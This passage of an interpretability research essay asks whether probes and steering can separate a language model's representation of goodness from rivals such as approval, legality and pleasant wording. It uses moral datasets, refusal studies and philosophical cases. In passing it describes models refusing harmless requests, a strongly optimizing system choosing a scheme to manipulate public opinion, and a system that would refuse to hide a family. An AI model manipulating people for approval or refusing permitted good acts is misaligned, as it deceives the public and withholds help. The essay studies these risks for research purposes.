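Levinstein and Herrmann had blamed such failures on the probing methods. Bao and colleagues argue instead that the less capable models don't represent truth consistently. The choice of layer is probably also part of the explanation. Bao and colleagues used one layer per model, and for Llama-3.1-8B they used layer 12. In the version of that model that Poulis and colleagues studied, the two directions were equally strong at about that layer.

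Further training of a model can also change a probe's results. Laubrock (2026) found in *Represented but misread* that probes trained on simple statements ranked negated statements in reverse order in the base versions of the models OLMo 2 and Apertus. The order was correct after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example dialogues.

Neither side of this dispute considers the training set. If a probe trained only on affirmative statements classifies negated ones correctly, the formula above shows only that the stable part is stronger than the reversing part. The probe may still contain all of the reversing part. Using a better layer or a more capable model can therefore produce the right answers without separating the two directions, although it does make them easier to separate.

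Wording alone may also explain some of the reversal. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) proposes comparing every probe with a floor, the score that simple features of the input can reach without the model's activations. For probes trained on statements about cities and tested on their negations, the floor is 0.35, which is below chance. A researcher could set a floor for a goodness probe by training a classifier on only the words of the anchor cases and testing it on the conflict cases. If the classifier does as well as the probe, the conflict cases provide no evidence that the probe found more than pleasant or unpleasant wording.

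### Harmfulness and refusal

Chat models usually refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, so harmfulness and refusal nearly form a diagonal set. A direction that separates refused harmful requests from answered harmless ones could represent harmfulness, refusal or a mixture. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) resolves this by examining harmful requests that a model answers and harmless ones that it refuses. For example, a model might refuse a harmless request to explain how to "kill" a computer process.

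The researchers averaged the activations of each ordinary group, then checked which average the exceptions were closer to. At the last token of the request, the exceptions grouped by harmfulness. At the end of the whole prompt, after the formatting that chat models add to a request, they grouped by whether the model refused. The same ordinary cases therefore gave different concepts at two positions only a few tokens apart, and the researchers needed the exceptions to tell which concept each position gave.

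They also ran a test in which the two concepts call for different outputs. After giving the model a request, they asked whether the request could cause harm, to be answered with "no" or an equivalent of "yes". Adding the harmfulness direction to the activations for a harmless request tended to change the answer from "no" to "yes", while adding the refusal direction usually left it at "no". This is stronger evidence than the grouping alone because the two directions affected the model's answers differently.

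The result shows that a model can represent two concepts separately even when they almost always go together in its behaviour. This gives some hope that models also represent goodness and approval separately. The result doesn't measure how close goodness is to harmlessness, because harmfulness here applies to requests, while in the running example it applies to acts.

### How much of this carries over to goodness?

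The algebra for truth and negation works for any two concepts that agree throughout the training set. Let g be the part of the activation that changes with goodness and a the part that changes with approval. On agreed cases, the difference of averages points along g + a. On equally strong conflict cases, the gap between that direction's scores for good and bad acts is proportional to |g|² − |a|², whatever the cosine between g and a. A probe trained only on agreed cases could therefore do well on conflict cases only because the model represents goodness more strongly than approval.

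Such a probe would still fail when approval is extreme. Suppose g has length 1, a has length 0.8, and they are perpendicular. An act with a goodness score of +1 and an approval score of −1 gets 1 − 0.64 = 0.36 and counts as good. If its approval score is −2, it gets 1 − 1.28 = −0.28 and counts as bad. A probe can therefore do well on a set of mild conflict cases and still misclassify a good act that everyone hates.

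The image experiments are a less reliable guide to how many anchor cases are needed. Park and colleagues could put any texture on any digit without changing the digit, whereas changing how people react to an act may also change how good it is. The image labels were also certain, while judges will probably make more mistakes on moral conflict cases. Finally, a model's goodness direction could partly consist of its directions for approval and harmlessness, whereas texture is not part of a digit's shape.

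Some of the remedies don't transfer either. The probes that were most robust to random backgrounds used outlines of the object in each image, but a story's goodness can't be outlined like a car in a photograph. For text, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues suggest varying features that should make no difference, such as spelling or language. A researcher training a goodness probe could vary the length, tone and setting of each case to reduce the influence of these incidental features, but approval and legality would stay correlated with goodness unless the researcher varied them too.

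The truth experiments are closer to the moral problem because they involve language models and an abstract concept. Conflict cases were also easy to produce. Adding "not" to a statement reverses its truth in a way that hardly anyone disputes, so researchers could make hundreds of negated statements from one template. No single word reverses approval without changing goodness. The nearest equivalent is an added sentence, such as the one about the neighbours who despise the couple in the hiding place. A researcher would have to check each time that the sentence changes the model's approval score but not its goodness score.

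## Can a case be both uncontroversial and discriminating?

People judge acts by different standards, such as the act's consequences or whether it respected everyone involved. Nearly everyone calls an act bad if it fails all the usual standards, but when the standards conflict, people's answers depend on which one they use. A researcher who keeps only cases with near-unanimous labels will therefore tend to throw out the conflict cases and end up with something close to a diagonal set.

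How many conflict cases an agreement filter removes depends on the number of judges and how much agreement it requires. Suppose that one case in five is a conflict case on which judges split 70 to 30, and that 97% of judges agree on each of the others. If the researcher asks five judges about each case and keeps it when at least four agree, 56% of the conflict cases pass, compared with 99% of the others. The share of conflict cases falls from 20% to 12%. If the researcher asks 100 judges and requires 95 to agree, almost no cases with a 70–30 split pass, and only about 6% of cases with a 90–10 split do. Asking more judges normally makes labels more reliable, but with a strict agreement rule it also removes more of the conflict cases, which are the informative ones.

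### How two moral datasets chose their cases

The ETHICS benchmark used both kinds of filter. In *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) wanted clear-cut examples and avoided divisive topics such as mercy killing and capital punishment. Five workers relabelled each short scenario about commonsense morality, and the researchers kept it if at least four agreed. The longer scenarios came from a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers kept posts with at least 100 votes if at least 95% of voters agreed. They put about 1,000 posts with nearly even votes into a separate, unlabelled set to test whether models can detect disagreement.

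In the low-ambiguity part of the MoralChoice survey, "follows the rule" predicts the label about as well as "is the better act", because of how the scenarios were designed. Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, built each scenario around one of ten rules, such as "do not deceive" or "do not break the law". They asked GPT-4 for situations with two possible actions, one that follows the rule and one that breaks it and is worse, and told it to make the choice obvious. They then removed duplicates, incoherent scenarios and any that annotators found ambiguous, which cut the set from 1,142 to 687.

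The prompt for MoralChoice's 680 high-ambiguity scenarios asked for a detail that makes breaking the rule more attractive, so these are the scenarios where goodness and rule-following are most likely to conflict. But annotators labeled only which rules each action broke, not which action was better. MoralChoice therefore has labels for the better action only where goodness and rule-following agree.

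Agreement on a label can also hide disagreement about the reasons for it. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) had three annotators relabel each of 500 ETHICS items. Annotators agreed on 88% of the final labels. When they judged an everyday act wrong, they also chose the relevant principles from a list of ten, including harm, honesty and respect. On average, the principles two annotators chose for the same act overlapped by only 42%. The overlap between people and language models was 35%, although the best models matched the majority's labels 89% of the time. An act can be wrong for several reasons at once, so annotators who choose different principles may still share the same standards, but the labels alone can't show whether they do.

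The selection effect is only a tendency. One low-ambiguity MoralChoice scenario concerns an amateur marathon runner who could take a shortcut. No law forbids it, nobody is likely to notice and disapprove, and the harm is hard to find. Annotators still judged it clearly better to stay on the course, while at least seven of the 28 models strongly preferred the shortcut.

Controversy doesn't guarantee a useful conflict either. In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) rewrote each high-ambiguity scenario in two versions, with doing nothing leading to opposite outcomes. They had a language model answer in the role of a utilitarian, a Kantian and adherents of three other ethical theories. At least two roles consistently favoured opposite outcomes in only 218 of 657 scenarios. That count is probably too low because it leaves out roles that changed their preferred outcome between versions.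 A model's imitation of a Kantian is also only a rough guide to Kantian ethics. Running the same test on the 687 low-ambiguity scenarios would measure the selection effect more directly.

*MoralReason* (2025) also labelled MoralChoice scenarios by ethical theory. The first of the two actions fitted utilitarianism in 58.5% of scenarios and deontology in 74.7%. If each theory always favours exactly one action, they must disagree on at least 16% of the scenarios.

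### Rivals that agreed cases can eliminate

Legality is easy to separate from goodness. In 1800, slavery was legal in much of the world, and almost nobody now defends it. Hendrycks and colleagues mention a five-year-old girl who was scouting for the Taliban. The law might have permitted soldiers to kill her, but that doesn't mean they should have.

Unpopular rescues, such as the hiding place, distinguish goodness from local approval. Old controversies that later generations have settled are a good source of such cases, because the laws and customs of the time favoured one answer and today's judges, who have no stake in the matter, agree on the other.

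Politely described cruelty can distinguish goodness from pleasant wording. For example, a nurse with a warm smile might tuck in an elderly patient whose painkillers she has just swapped for water. In ETHICS, a classifier that averages word meanings and ignores word order was right on 62.9% of ordinary commonsense cases, but on only 44.0% of cases that the researchers had selected for being hard for language models, which is worse than guessing. So even a dataset filtered for agreement contains many cases where wording is a bad guide to the correct label. Some of the hard cases may have wrong labels, though, because selecting cases that models get wrong also selects labelling mistakes.

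Each of these cases eliminates a crude rival but leaves a more refined one:

| Rival | Agreed case that eliminates it | Refined rival that survives |
|---|---|---|
| Legality | A trader sells a family where the law permits slavery. | What the law would say in a just society |
| Local approval | A couple hides a family despite the neighbours' contempt. | What today's informed judges approve of |
| Pleasant wording | A smiling nurse swaps a patient's painkillers for water. | How pleasant the events themselves are |

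The refined version of pleasantness is still easy to eliminate. A surgeon who amputates a crushed leg to save a life does something good that is horrible to read about. The other two are much harder to eliminate.

### Rivals that survive agreement

No set of consensus cases can distinguish goodness from the judges' approval, because what nearly all informed judges would say predicts the label of every consensus case by definition. If the judges share a mistake, as many educated people did about slavery in 1700, the consensus cases will contain it.

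"What people would endorse after full reflection" is a more respectable rival to goodness and nearly as hard to separate from it, because nobody can point to an agreed case where fully reflective people are wrong. Some philosophers think that to be good is to be what such people would endorse. If they are right, the two are the same thing and no case can separate them.

Total welfare and respect for rights are hard to eliminate for a different reason. Philosophers test moral theories against the cases they feel sure about, and they amend or abandon the theories that fail. An absolute ban on lying condemns someone who lies to a murderer about where the victim is hiding. Kant accepted that conclusion, but many later Kantians looked for a version of the theory that avoids it. An absolute right to property condemns a lost hiker who breaks into an empty cabin to survive a blizzard, so most defenders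 of rights allow exceptions in emergencies. Most theories that still have many defenders fit the agreed cases, or their defenders have an explanation for the cases they don't fit, so more agreed cases of the same kind will do little to separate them.

### The transplant case

The best-known case used to separate goodness from total welfare began with Philippa Foot, who asked in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect* (1967) why we may not kill people to obtain spare parts for patients who need them. Judith Jarvis Thomson developed the example in *The Trolley Problem* (1985). Five patients will die unless they get new organs. A healthy young man with the right blood type comes in for a check-up, and the surgeon could kill him and save all five, but he doesn't consent.

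Most people think the surgeon must not kill the man. But if nobody finds out and the operations succeed, killing him leaves four more people alive, so an act utilitarian can consistently accept it. If a researcher labels the killing "bad", this one case rules out total welfare, but only because the researcher has already decided that act utilitarianism is wrong. If act utilitarianism is right, the label is wrong in a way that matches a rival concept, respect for rights, and asking more judges won't correct it.

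Utilitarians can also deny that ordinary intuitions about the case conflict with their theory. In a real hospital, the killing might well come to light and frighten patients away. A judge who pictures a real hospital can call the killing bad on grounds of welfare alone, and a language model may represent the story in the same way. The transplant is then not a conflict case for the judge or the model. The researcher can add to the story that the killing is certain to stay secret and the transplant is certain to succeed, but judges may not believe it. If they do, utilitarians such as R. M. Hare reply that intuitions formed in ordinary life are a poor guide to such a strange situation.

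The label has nevertheless survived long disagreement about how to explain it. Foot argued that the duty not to harm people is stronger than the duty to help them. This also explains why the driver of a runaway tram may steer towards one person instead of five, since the driver kills someone either way. Thomson pointed out that many people would also let a bystander divert the tram, although a bystander who does nothing kills nobody. In 2008, Thomson decided that the bystander may not divert it after all, but still held that the surgeon may not kill. This makes the transplant a better anchor case than the bystander, although its long record doesn't make it neutral between the theories.

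Foot's distinction also affects how to judge language models' answers. Lee and colleagues call a model biased if it recommends doing nothing in both versions of a scenario, even though the outcomes are opposite. Averaged over eight models, this happened in about 30% of the scenarios that divided the ethical theories and about 12% of the others. One of the two answers must be wrong if only outcomes matter, but both could be right if doing harm is worse than allowing it. A researcher who uses models to label conflict cases, or who corrects their labels for this bias, therefore also has to take a side on whether doing harm is worse.

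### Moral fixed points

Terence Cuneo and Russ Shafer-Landau argue in *The Moral Fixed Points* (2014) that some moral claims are true because of what moral concepts mean. Their examples include the claims that it is wrong to torture people just for fun and to break a promise merely for convenience when someone is relying on it. On their view, a person who denies these claims doesn't fully understand what "wrong" means. If so, such cases would be ideal anchors, because their labels could hardly be mistaken.

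Bart Streumer and Daan Evers replied in 2016 that moral error theorists are a counterexample. Error theorists think that no act is really wrong, so they deny all the fixed points, yet they seem to understand moral concepts as well as anyone else. This objection matters little for the use of fixed points as anchor cases, because a researcher looking for a goodness direction only needs to know how the concept sorts acts, and error theorists can agree about that.

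The larger problem is that fixed points don't separate goodness from its closest rivals. Phrases like "just for fun" and "merely for convenience" remove almost everything that could count in favour of the act, so it is normally wrong by the standards of total welfare, respect for rights and reflective endorsement. A researcher could create a conflict with total welfare by adding a million spectators who enjoy the torture. But the fixed point would then no longer settle whether the act is wrong overall, because Cuneo and Shafer-Landau claim only that such acts are wrong *pro tanto*, meaning that other considerations might outweigh what counts against them. Fixed points can still rule out legality and local approval, because torture for fun is wrong even where it is legal and popular.

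### What a disputed label is worth

By the earlier error bound, the value of a conflict case is proportional to −ln(2√(η(1 − η))). If a conflict case with 10% label errors has a value of 1, the others are worth:

| Label error rate η | Value of a conflict case | Value of an agreed case |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3.2 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.44 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.17 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

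A conflict case with an error rate of 0.4 is worth only one twenty-fifth as much as one with an error rate of 0.1. Even so, a few dozen badly disputed conflict cases are more useful than a million cases about wallets and robberies, because a case on which the concepts agree can't help tell them apart, even if its label is certain.

The error rate in real disputes may be lower than 0.4. In *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), three annotators read 100 everyday dilemmas, and any two of them agreed on the preferable action 65 to 69% of the time. If each annotator makes independent errors at a rate η, two of them agree with probability 1 − 2η(1 − η), so η is about 0.2. Conflict cases as disputed as these would be worth a little under half as much as cases with 10% errors. The annotators agreed about 98% of the time on what would be best for the person in the dilemma, so it can be easier to get firm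 labels for a rival concept than for goodness.

However, judges who follow different standards don't make independent errors. Suppose a researcher is 60% confident that killing one person to save five is wrong, and writes 147 versions of the transplant case with different organs and hospitals. If that conviction is mistaken, all 147 labels are wrong. The first label multiplies the odds of goodness against total welfare by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and the other 146 add nothing. A single case whose label the researcher is 98% sure of multiplies the odds by 49. Adding more disputed cases helps only if their labels rest on different convictions.

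### Does steering provide independent evidence?

Besides using labelled cases, a researcher could steer the model, which means adding a candidate direction to its activations, and see whether it starts to favour good acts or popular ones. These two effects look the same for ordinary acts, so the test has to use questions with different answers for the two concepts, as the question about harm did for harmfulness and refusal. For the hiding place, the researcher could ask whether the neighbours approve and, separately, whether the couple acted wrongly. This still requires conflict cases, but the researcher can see which answer changed without settling a disputed moral label.

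Even a clear effect may not single out one direction. In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) steered two models towards five traits, including politeness and truthfulness. They used two directions for each trait; one was a difference of averages and the other was the direction along which the activations varied most. The cosines between these directions ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but the trait scores of the resulting texts never differed by more than about a quarter of a standard deviation. They attribute this to directions that have no effect on later layers. If adding v₀ doesn't change the output, then to a first approximation v and v + v₀ have the same effect.

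This is a real limitation of steering, but the experiments probably exaggerate it. Two directions that partly oppose each other may seem to have the same effect because neither had much effect on the trait. Venkatesh and Kurapath also measured the models' raw scores for every possible next token. Adding a random perpendicular direction of the same length as the steering vector changed these scores 54 to 105% as much as the original steering had. The added directions therefore did affect later layers, even though the trait scores hardly changed. In another test, scores for truthfulness and agreeableness differed by about 0.7 standard deviations. A researcher who measures only how moral the outputs sound could easily miss a difference that would show up on conflict cases.

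Steering one concept can also change others. Mueller and colleagues steered features from sparse autoencoders, which are networks that describe each activation using only a few active features. Most features detected just one concept, but increasing a concept's feature affected that concept, on average, only 25 to 84% as much as it affected all the others combined, depending on the model and method. A feature that responds only to goodness could therefore still make a model's answers more approving or more law-abiding. The effects of two features added up almost exactly, so a researcher might be able to combine features to cancel the unwanted effects, but would first need to measure goodness and approval separately in the output.

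### Learning concepts from pairs of texts

Sparse shift autoencoders, the method that learned from pairs of texts in Mueller and colleagues' experiment, need no concept labels. In *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2026) give the example of "pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame", which differ in three concepts and share two. The method looks for a set of directions that explains the difference between each pair with as few changes as possible.

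Joshi and colleagues prove, under several assumptions, that this recovers a separate direction for each changing concept. The model must represent the concepts linearly, and no direction can be a combination of the others. The pairs must also vary enough that no two concepts always change together. A set of pairs in which goodness and approval always rise or fall together would fail for the same reason as a diagonal set.

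This approach could avoid some disputed labels. A researcher could write the hiding-place story twice, once with admiring neighbours and once with contemptuous ones, and no judge would have to say whether the couple did right. But the proof fixes the directions only up to their order and scale, so the method doesn't show which direction is goodness or, because the scale can be negative, which end of it is good. The researcher still needs labelled cases to name the directions, including conflict cases to tell goodness from approval. It may be easier to name the rival concepts first, since a story can state what the neighbours think. But removing their directions from the list would still leave any rivals that nobody had thought of.

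The proof's assumptions are doubtful for the concepts most similar to goodness. The proof assumes that the model's goodness direction is not a combination of the other directions, but it is one if it is a sum of directions for welfare, rights and so on. And if goodness depends on welfare, a change in welfare will usually change goodness too, so keeping goodness fixed would require something else in the story to compensate exactly. The method therefore looks most promising for approval, legality and wording, which agreed cases can already separate from goodness, and least promising for total welfare and respect for rights.

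### Do the remaining ties matter?

The cases where similar concepts differ may matter little in ordinary use. Total welfare and respect for rights coincide on nearly everything people ask a chatbot to do, and users rarely have to decide whether to kill a healthy visitor for organs that would save five patients. If two directions label one request in a thousand differently, choosing the wrong one causes at most one extra error per thousand requests. People who disagree about moral theory also live and work together without settling the question.

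A system that optimizes strongly looks for the highest-scoring option rather than sampling at random, and that option may be one where the two concepts differ. Suppose that approval and goodness are equal for almost every option and have a standard deviation of 1. One option in a million is a scheme to manipulate public opinion, with an approval score of +10 and a goodness score of −10. The correlation between the two concepts is 0.9998, and 400 random anchor cases would almost certainly not include such a scheme. A system that picks the option with the highest approval score out of 100 will find such a scheme only once in 10,000 searches. A system that picks from ten million options will almost always find one and choose it, because the best ordinary option has an approval score of only about 5.

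Strong optimization is not always this dangerous. If both scores follow bell curves with a correlation of 0.99, the most popular of ten million options is on average 99% as good as the best one. The danger comes from rare options that score extremely high on the rival concept but not on goodness. Such options probably exist for approval, since deceiving people is one way to win their approval. They may also exist for total welfare, if enough small pleasures can outweigh a terrible injustice. Act utilitarians and their critics disagree about whether accepting the injustice in that case would be a mistake.

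A researcher who can't break a tie could keep all the surviving candidates and let the system act only when every one of them scores the act favourably. That would block the manipulation scheme, because its goodness score is very low. But every rival left on the list can also block good acts. If approval is still on the list, the system will refuse to hide the family.
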